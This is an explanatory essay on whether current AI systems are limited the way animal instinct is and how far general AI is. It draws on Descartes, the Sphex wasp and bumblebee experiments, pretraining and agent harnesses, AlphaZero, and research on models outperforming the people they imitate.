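# Are current AI systems bounded by something like instinct, and how far away is general AI?

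## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. In the early 2010s, almost everyone in the field agreed that existing programs fell short of it. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained the shortfall by comparing programs with animals. A bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but can't learn to build a hive. A human who watches them can learn to do both. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that humans were the only living things with this ability, and that the AI of their day lacked it too.

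The AI described in the chapter was narrow in a way that today's is not. A draft of the chapter is dated 2011, and the published version appeared in a Cambridge handbook in 2014. It described programs with "a deliberately programmed competence only in a single, restricted domain", like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. A chatbot of 2026 can discuss hives, dams and checkers in one conversation, though nobody programmed it to discuss any of them. The comparison as Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote it therefore no longer fits the leading systems. People who still find it apt must mean that a system has a fixed set of skills, however large that set has become.

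### The argument in six steps

Spelled out, the updated version runs as follows.

1. Today's AI systems do things that nobody programmed them to do or showed them how to do.
2. Training nevertheless fixes what they can do, as evolution fixes an animal's instincts.
3. Human thought extends itself, without any limit that one could state in advance.
4. General intelligence requires thought that extends itself in this way.
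5. So current systems are not generally intelligent.
6. So general AI is far away.

Here, a thinker "extends itself" when it adds to its own concepts, skills or ways of learning, not just its store of facts, and then builds on what it added. People did this when they invented written numerals and later used them to do algebra.

Step 1 is a concession that no later step depends on. It is there because the older complaint, that machines only do what their programmers tell them, no longer works. The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4. The claim about human thought in step 3 gives step 4 some support, since humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, but a feature of the only example, such as sleep, need not be a requirement. The argument grew out of a comparison by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were more careful. They thought it debatable whether human intelligence is general,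 given how much better people are at some cognitive tasks than at others, and claimed only that it applies far more widely than the intelligence of other animals. Step 4 needs a stronger claim than this difference of degree.

The comparison with evolution in step 2 can also be used against that step. Evolution produced the human brain too, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had faced anything like a vacuum. So a mind shaped by a blind process for other purposes isn't necessarily limited to those purposes. Anyone who defends step 2 needs a further reason to think that training produces a system more like a beaver than a human.

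Step 6 does not follow from step 5. Step 5 describes existing systems, while step 6 is a forecast, and a limit on today's systems may not apply to next year's. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving maths and science problems that need novel insight. The report came out in February and drew on evidence from before December 2025. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

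The fall of one bound shows that the argument needs a premise about how hard the missing ability is to build, though it doesn't guarantee that the next bound will fall as fast. People who accept something close to step 5 can disagree completely about that difficulty. For example, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode on why AI models stop learning, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he considers one of the main obstacles to continued learning, the tendency of new training to wipe out old skills, "totally curable", and has founded a company with Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

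### How developers make a model

Whether training fixes what a system can do depends on what training is and on what happens afterwards. To see both, suppose the treasurer of a community garden finds that the year's accounts show $54 less than the bank statement and asks an AI agent to find out why. Much of what shapes the agent's answer happened in training, months before the treasurer made the request.

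The model's training began with pretraining. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. At every position, the network gives each possible token a probability. If the token that actually came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 1.61 when p is 0.2 and about 0.22 when p is 0.8. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The resulting network is called a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

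Nobody writes bookkeeping rules into the network, but plenty of text about bookkeeping mentions that a discrepancy divisible by 9 often means someone has swapped two digits. (Swapping the digits of a two-digit number turns 10a + b into 10b + a, a difference of 9(a − b).) A network that has become good at predicting such passages can produce this trick where it applies, even for a sum of money that appears in none of them.

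A base model is still an awkward thing to use. It continues text, so it might well follow the treasurer's question with three more questions, as if the page were a web forum. Developers therefore train it further, and Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists the three methods they use:

- Supervised finetuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
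- Preference finetuning makes the kinds of output that people prefer more likely.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code that must pass tests. The model produces attempts, the program marks them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever led to the correct ones.

Reinforcement learning, the last of these methods, matters most for the argument. Unlike supervised finetuning, it needs no demonstration to imitate, only a way to tell success from failure, so it can reward an approach that no person ever demonstrated. It is also no longer a minor final step. The safety report found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. In the treasurer's case, the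 model would have acquired through reinforcement learning the habit of opening the files and running the numbers before it answered.

### What happens when someone uses it

After training, the weights stop changing. *Memento-Skills* (2026) explains that most agents run on a frozen model because updating the weights continually is expensive and complicated. The model assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to each possible output y, where x is everything in its input and θ stands for the weights. θ is the same for the treasurer as for every other user of that model, and the conversation doesn't change it, so any adaptation has to come through x. Developers do release updated versions, but their staff make these by retraining the model, which is different from a person getting better at a job by doing it.

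However, a model can get a lot of new information from its input x. Suppose the garden's folder holds notes explaining its private codes, in which "N7h" means half of plot 7 on the north side, at half the usual fee. No training text contained that code, but once the notes are in the input, a good model can apply them to every row of the accounts. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change any of the model's weights.

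The model's own writing also becomes part of x. Current systems write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Each token of it joins the input for the next token, so early partial results are available later. The safety report illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and correctly chose coffee. For the treasurer, the model might note that 54 is 9 times 6, conclude that two swapped digits would have to differ by 6, and list the candidates: 60 for 06, 71 for 17, 82 for 28, and 93 for 39.

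To check those candidates something has to open the files, and a model by itself only turns text into more text. The rest is the work of the harness, the software around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the treasurer's request would pass through a similar harness like this:

1. The harness assembles the input: general instructions, a list of the tools available, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder, and finally the treasurer's message.
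2. The model produces some reasoning and a tool call, which is a request in a set format to run a command, here one that lists the files.
3. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the input, and sends the whole thing to the model again.
4. The cycle repeats. The model calls for the notes, the accounts and the bank statement, and then writes a short script to compare them.
5. The script turns up a payment of $82 that someone entered as $28. The model produces an ordinary message explaining this, with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

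An agent is a model running in a loop of this kind. Each request Codex sends is self-contained and includes the conversation so far, so the model has information from earlier steps only because the harness put it back. Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the accumulated material with a shorter substitute.

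A month later the treasurer opens a new conversation, and the garden's codes are gone unless the notes file goes into the input again or the harness saved something from last time. Saved notes can improve an agent's later work. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave agents with frozen weights an external memory built from the verdicts and corrections on their earlier work, and the agents then solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adapting through the input with updating the weights after release. Its results favour studying the two together, because reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses its saved experience.

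This exposes an ambiguity in step 2. "What they can do" may refer to the model, whose weights are fixed in ordinary use, or to the whole system of model, harness and stored notes, which can be better at its job in December than it was in November. The first reading is close to fact, but step 5 doesn't follow from it. The second would support step 5, but it is an empirical claim that needs testing. It is not obviously false, because adding notes about plot codes to a file is very different from forming a new concept that makes further concepts possible.

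AI is improving fast on tasks whose answers anyone can check, like the treasurer's puzzle. The evaluation group METR grades each task by how long it takes people, and in its original chart the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this record. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace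 the best human AI researchers, a narrower milestone than AGI, by the end of 2027. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing far shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts assume.

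## What instinct is and whether the comparison fits

Step 2 of the argument likens a trained model to an animal acting on instinct. René Descartes compared machines with animals in this way in part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He also imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two tests for telling them from real people.

One test was conversation. Descartes thought no machine could arrange its words to suit whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. He accepted that an inventor could build a machine that asks what you want when you touch it in one place and cries out in pain when you touch it in another. The other test was breadth. A machine might do some things better than any human, as a clock keeps better time, and still fail completely at others. These failures would show that machines act "solely from the disposition of their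 organs", meaning the way their parts are arranged. Descartes thought animals were like this too, since many of them beat people at one task and show no skill at others.

Descartes based the breadth test on an argument about numbers. A machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, and there are far more situations in life than any machine could have arrangements for. Reason, by contrast, is "an universal instrument" that works on every occasion. He therefore called it "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to cope with everything that people cope with.

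Descartes' premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts is weak, because a neural network uses the same weights to check accounts and to write a sonnet. Today's chatbots pass the conversation test as he stated it. He also assumed that a creature with more reason than people would beat them at everything, so an animal that beats them at only one thing must have none. But human abilities are uneven too, so uneven abilities alone don't show that an animal lacks reason.

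Still, his machines have all the features that people usually have in mind when they call behaviour instinctive:

- It is in place before the animal first uses it.
- Particular cues set it off.
- It works in only one domain.
- It is blind to its purpose: the animal doesn't grasp what the behaviour is for.

Deer mice provide a clear example of the first mark. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) reports that pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The last mark is harder to test because a mouse can't tell us whether it knows what a burrow is for. Researchers usually change the situation so that the routine no longer serves its purpose, then see whether the animal continues it.

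### The wasp and its burrow

The most famous test of this kind involves a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The engineer Dean Wooldridge described it in a 1963 book about the brain. The wasp paralyses a cricket to feed her young, carries it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside to look around. Then she comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to look again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times.

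Wooldridge thought the behaviour resembled a computer's subroutines, stored in permanent memory and called up by certain inputs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the story a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1982, and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used it over three decades, partly to describe a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only in ways that are harder to detect.

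Many real wasps don't behave like the one in the story. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also visited a second colony, where the wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three trials. At a third site, the wasps repeated the full routine every time. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tested a wasp that changed her routine after her prey had been moved four to seven times. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the popular science book he probably used described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

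The best data come from the biologist Jane Brockmann, who tested 31 wasps in a five-year study published in 1985. She put each wasp's prey in up to 15 wrong positions, one after another. Twelve wasps went back inside every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. Repetition was slightly more common than escape in this group. But a third of the wasps abandoned the behaviour within 15 trials, so it isn't a fixed program in Wooldridge's sense.

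The repetition may also not be stupid. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. The ethologist Walter Teschner found that some wasps of a related genus go inside to turn around, so they can't skip the visit without learning to turn somewhere else. He also watched one wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar fast enough at the burrow entrance. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

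Keijzer points out that people have used the story for opposite purposes. Fabre, who rejected evolution, took it to show that insects lack real minds. Later writers used it to suggest that human minds are mechanical too. Neither conclusion follows from one wasp's forty trips, and a single striking blunder by a chatbot is equally weak evidence about what chatbots can do.

### Bees that learn strange things

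The wasp experiments test whether an insect can drop part of a routine it already has. Experiments with bumblebees go further by using tasks with no close counterpart in a bee's natural life.

In 2017 a team in London trained bees to roll a ball to a central goal for a sip of sugar water. *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* (Milius, 2017) describes how ten untrained bees each watched an expert score three times, then succeeded in almost every attempt of their own. Bees that saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet did less well, and only a few bees worked out the task with no demonstration. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) reports that observers who had seen a ball rolled a long way used the ball nearest the goal, even when it was a different colour. They would have fetched the far ball if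 they had merely copied the movement.

However, the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson told Milius that bees already drag nest material around while moving backwards, as they did with the ball. The bees may therefore have put an old movement to a new use. That would still count against a strict version of the third mark, since the movement would have left its original domain.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) later tested a harder task in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. They built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained a few bees, which took about two days each and required a temporary reward under the blue tab. Five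 of the fifteen untrained bees that foraged alongside the trained ones learned the whole sequence without ever getting a reward for the first step.

The five bees that learned had all watched a demonstrator squeeze between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five whose demonstrator pushed the tabs separately learned anything. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing brought the unrewarded step closer to the sugar, so that ordinary learning from reward could connect them. An observer following close behind would have squeezed through the gap too, so it may not have needed to imitate anything. The experiment shows that bees can pick up a behaviour they seem unable to discover alone. But the behaviour originated with the researchers, who had to coax the first bees into it. No bee invented a new skill that others could build on, as people often do.

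The bee that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, able to build hives and nothing else, is therefore too simple. Some bees also opened an easier, one-step box without a demonstrator, as Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*. Humans are far ahead, but the difference between human learning and insect behaviour is one of degree on at least the first three marks. A model can therefore fall short of a human without belonging in the same category as the wasp.

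### If pretraining is the model's evolution

Applying any of this to a model requires deciding which part of the model's history corresponds to an animal's evolution and which part to its life. One common answer is that pretraining corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to learning within a lifetime.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, partly accepts this comparison. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution". Evolution builds so much into a zebra that it can run within minutes of birth, and pretraining likewise builds a great deal into a model before anyone uses it. But he distrusts comparisons with animals and says models are more like ghosts, because evolution shaped animals through survival, whereas developers train models to imitate what people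 have written on the internet.

Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Zador's arithmetic gives good reason to think Patel is right about evolution, at least for large brains. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, so about 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full wiring diagram takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. The wiring diagram is therefore about 600,000 times too big to fit in the genome.

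The genome can't contain the wiring of a human brain, although it can specify every connection in a very small nervous system, such as a roundworm's, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The human genome contains rules for growing a brain, and experience fills in much of the rest. For example, young rats begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. Their tendency to make maps is innate, but they learn what each map contains. A trained model has no limit like the genome's, because developers copy every one of its weights exactly.

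Zador thinks the bottleneck may be an advantage, because rules that have to be short also tend to be general. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) supports this with artificial networks. Compressing their wiring into a small "genome" pushed them towards simple circuits that they could reuse and adapt. Karpathy has a similar worry about models. He replied to Patel that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds internal machinery for learning from whatever is in the input. He suspects that models rely too much on the knowledge and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet, so he would like to remove most of the knowledge and keep the machinery.

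If pretraining is like evolution, step 2 is weaker, because evolution produced learners as well as instincts. Zador explains when evolution favours each. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally good, the first species wins. But if conditions change within a single lifetime, a species that learns can end up performing better. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, for example, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

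Pretraining text is much more like the second case. Each document has its own names, abbreviations and subject, and a network that picks these up from the first page will predict the second page better. So training favors learning from the text at hand, not just storing responses. Even early models showed this ability. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled giving one a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to new data (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

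On this reading, step 2 depends on how much a model can learn from its input. Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles, such as ARC-AGI, are designed to measure that directly. The "lifetime" here is also very short, usually a single conversation.

### If training is the learning

The other answer is that training corresponds to education. Engineers use the word "learning" in this sense when they say a network learns by storing regularities from the data in its weights. Zador thinks "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name, because training has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. Evolution shapes the starting point of an animal's brain over generations, and the animal then learns during its own life, but a network starts from random weights.

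Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution more firmly. The animals in a generation perform many billions of learning steps between them. When they die, what they learned is lost, and evolution keeps only a slight change in which traits are common. Training a network loses much less, because each adjustment goes directly into the weights and the next one builds on it.

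If Pope is right, calling a model's abilities instincts is a mistake about when its "use" began. An accountant knew how to read a balance sheet before this morning's client arrived, but nobody calls that an instinct, because she learned it. A model's knowledge of balance sheets would also be learned, and the model would resemble a person who studied for years and then lost the ability to form lasting memories, which is a serious limitation but a different one from a beaver's.

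A defender of step 2 can still say that the education was bad. Patel put a version of this to Amodei, drawing on Rich Sutton's criticism of language models. He asked why companies build special training environments to teach models to use Excel, a web browser or the messaging program Slack if models can learn on the fly as people do. Amodei replied that the aim is to make training broad enough for skills to carry over to tasks outside it. He had seen this happen with text, where the first GPT model trained on a narrow range of writing and didn't generalise well, but its successor generalised better after training on a much wider range.

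Amodei conceded that it remains unexplained why models need trillions of words, far more than any human hears. He places pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This seems about right as a description, but it means the comparison can't support step 2 by itself, because the same training run looks like evolution or like school depending on which features one picks. It's more useful to look at the four marks one at a time.

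### Scoring the four marks

The table below applies them to the wasp and to three machines: Deep Blue, the chess program from the original comparison; a bare language model, with no harness; and an agent of the kind that found the treasurer's $54.

| | Is it in place before use? | Do particular cues set it off? | Does it work in only one domain? | Is it blind to its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
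| *Sphex* at her burrow | Mostly, but some wasps change the routine | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Deep Blue | Yes | Only chess positions, but it computes each move | Yes | Partly: it looks for winning moves and nothing else |
| Bare language model | The weights are, but its responses depend on the input | No, almost any text will do | No, though it is limited to text | Unclear |
| Agent of 2026 | The weights are, but its notes can change | A request starts it, then its own results steer it | No, though it mostly works on computers | Partly |

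Deep Blue shows why cues and domain need separate columns. It examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, using rules of thumb to decide which lines of play deserved attention (Shadbolt, 2022, *From So Simple a Beginning*). Unlike a stored routine, it could therefore find a good reply to a position nobody had ever seen, but its skill was useless outside chess. The bare language model's weights are as fixed as Deep Blue's program, yet it can discuss almost anything.

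The last column is the hardest to fill in. A language model can explain what a bank reconciliation is for, which no wasp could do for a burrow inspection, but a good explanation doesn't guarantee that the purpose guides what the model does. An agent's actions are better evidence. A good agent doing the treasurer's reconciliation would have kept looking if it had found a $54 error that didn't account for the difference between the two balances. By contrast, the models whose evaluations METR's staff found useless had produced work that had the form of an evaluation but didn't meet the need behind it. That is at least a little sphexish, although people new to a job do it too.

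Step 2 is an inference from the first column to the third: because training fixes the weights, the system can only do a limited range of things. Human beings are a counterexample. A baby's capacity to learn is in place before she uses it, yet it lets her grow up to be a beekeeper or a dam engineer. How much fixed weights limit a model depends on what training put in them. If training gave the model only a large stock of responses, it is limited to those responses and recombinations of them. If training also gave it methods for working out new responses, fixed weights are a much looser constraint, and a defender of step 2 has to show separately that those methods can't go beyond the examples they came from.

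## How a system can do better than its teachers

Step 1 of the argument is that today's systems do things nobody programmed them to do or showed them how to do. A system might do this by giving an answer nobody wrote down for it, by outperforming the people who built it or whose work it learned from, or by succeeding at a kind of task that appears nowhere in its training. The first is easy, since a pocket calculator does it with almost any long multiplication. The other two are harder, and how a system manages them matters for step 2, because some ways of outperforming its teachers leave a system as confined as the beaver.

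### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She thought the engine could originate nothing and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She meant that people had to supply the method, but the engine could still find answers they didn't already have. She hoped it would settle calculations too long for anyone to do reliably, such as the coefficients that describe the Moon's motion. Astronomers' published values agreed exactly for only 101 of these coefficients, out of about 295.

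The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) agreed that Lovelace had no evidence of anything more in the machines she knew about, but he rejected two stronger versions of her remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised Turing, and he blamed the contrary view on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict new ones.

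Surprise is weak evidence of ability, though, because dice are unpredictable too. Turing's better reply is that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". People can order such a machine to learn a skill without knowing how to write instructions for the skill itself.

### Search finds moves nobody listed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to show that a machine can be both better than its makers and unpredictable to them. If machines could do only what people tell them, the programmers would have had to enter a move by hand for every position. There are far too many positions for that, and even if there weren't, they would have entered the moves they thought best, and the machine would have played no better than they did. None of them could have beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Deep Blue did.

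The extra strength came from search. Suppose a program must choose between two moves. After move A, the opponent has two replies, one that leaves the program a pawn ahead (+1) and one that leaves it a queen behind (−9). After move B, every reply leaves the game level (0). A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth −9, B is worth 0, and the program plays B. It computes this choice from the rules and a way of scoring the positions at the end of each line, without being given the move.

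*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess machine that combined human-designed scoring of positions with search. After Kasparov won a first match in 1996, the team spent most of its time improving the scoring, and raised the number of features the machine recognised in a position from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific problems in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In the 1997 rematch, the machine used this scoring to evaluate the positions its search reached. A three-minute search looked about 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went further along lines where one side had few sensible replies.

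Deep Blue illustrates the mistake Turing described. Its makers knew the rules of chess and had put in everything they could about good positions, but they couldn't work out all the consequences of what they knew. They could be confident that its moves would tend to lead towards a win without knowing what those moves would be.

### Self-play makes its own lessons

Deep Blue still depended on people to decide which positions were good. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built for the board game Go, learned to judge them. The team first trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time (Silver and Hassabis 2016, *AlphaGo*). To beat the best players rather than mimic them, the team then had versions of the network play thousands of games against each other and adjusted it to favor moves that led to wins. The team also used these games to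 train a "value network" to estimate who would win from any position. When AlphaGo played, its search used the policy network to pick out moves worth considering and the value network to judge the positions they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. At Move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on an empty part of the fifth line, and commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that a hundred or so moves later the stone was where AlphaGo needed it. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), AlphaGo estimated that only 1 human player in 10,000 would have chosen that move. A system that only imitated human players would have played it about once in 10,000 tries, so AlphaGo's preference for it must have come from search and self-play. People can also find moves this unlikely.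 Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds for Move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which helped him win it.

DeepMind then dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero only the rules and a network with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move, written **p**, and a prediction v of the result. Training repeats a short cycle:

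1. From the current position, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried much. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**.
2. The program chooses a move using **π** and continues like this for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
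3. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

Each cycle can improve on the last because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to choose those moves without a search, so the next search starts from better guesses. The results of finished games stop the network's predictions of what wins from drifting away from what actually wins.

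AlphaZero had no human teacher whose skill could have limited its own. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, and during training it rediscovered the dozen most popular human openings. In 100 games against Stockfish, the finished version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

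The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. But only the training method is general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy can't play Go. The method also needs rules a computer can run millions of times and a result it can score, and most human work has neither.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

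AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. A base model is trained only to predict text, without such a signal. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether such a model can still do better than the best person it imitates. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess, kept only those by players below a certain rating, and trained small language models to predict the written record of each game. They did not give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

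The model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500, and so did the one trained on players rated up to 1300. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage scores about 95% of the available points, so the first model was much stronger than the players it learned from. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

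A short theorem in the paper shows that an imitator that chooses moves in the same proportions as its teachers can't beat the best of them. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that player i makes move y in position x, and suppose that each of k players contributes equally to the data. A perfect imitator then learns the average of the players, f̄ = (1/k)Σfᵢ. If R is the average quality of a player's moves, then R(f̄) = (1/k)ΣR(fᵢ), which can't exceed the R of the best player.

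The solution is to change how the model picks a move from the probabilities it has learned. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls this. A sampler typically raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling at τ = 1 leaves them unchanged. At τ = 0.5 the top move's probability rises to about 66%, and at τ = 0.1 it exceeds 99%. The chess models reached their best ratings at τ = 0.001, where they almost always played the move they rated most probable.

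Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time. The first player makes blunder A the other 60% of the time, and the second makes blunder B. Averaged across both players, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. A model that copies these proportions is right 40% of the time, like its teachers, but a model that always plays the most probable move is always right.

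Zhang and colleagues prove that a system sampling its moves at a low enough temperature beats every teacher if and only if it would also do so by always playing the most probable move. It would, for example, if it learned from a single expert who plays perfectly apart from random slips, or from a group of specialists who each play perfectly in their own kind of position and at random elsewhere.

The theorem assumes that every teacher votes on every position. But after about 15 moves, almost every chess game has reached a position that occurs nowhere else in the data, so there are no other votes to count. The model has to treat similar positions alike, so what looks like simple averaging already involves some generalisation.

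The improvement was also concentrated in relatively few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that the model mostly avoids blunders.

### When a vote helps and when it doesn't

A vote works in the same way. Suppose 21 players each choose between two moves, each picks the right one with probability 0.6, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least 11 players are. The probability of this is the sum of C(21, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4²¹⁻ʲ for j from 11 to 21, or about 83%, compared with 60% for each player alone.

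With more possible answers, the right one can be the most common without having a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. Each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature. On a typical question, about 20 experts would agree on the true answer, while the other 80 would be split among many wrong ones.

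This depends on people making different mistakes. If the 21 chess players had all learned from the same bad book and always erred together, the majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as each player. Partly shared mistakes are nearly as damaging. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its votes are correlated: n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the size of the group and γ is the correlation. If γ is 0.2, the 21 players are worth 4.2 independent ones, and no group of any size would be worth more than 5.

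Traps are worse, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong move. Suppose a quarter of positions contain a trap that only 15% of players see through, and 75% of players find the right move everywhere else. The average player is right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15). As the group grows, the majority gets closer to being right in every ordinary position and wrong in every trap, so its accuracy can never exceed 75%.

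Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

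A model can't easily correct its own mistakes by majority vote either. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts at a question. If a wrong answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and each round uses 32 attempts, the model has at least a 98% chance of still favouring that answer after ten rounds. This result applies to a model adapting to one question in isolation. Training on many questions together can do better, because learning from one can correct another. AlphaZero avoided this problem because its reward depended on the result of the game, not on agreement among its simulations.

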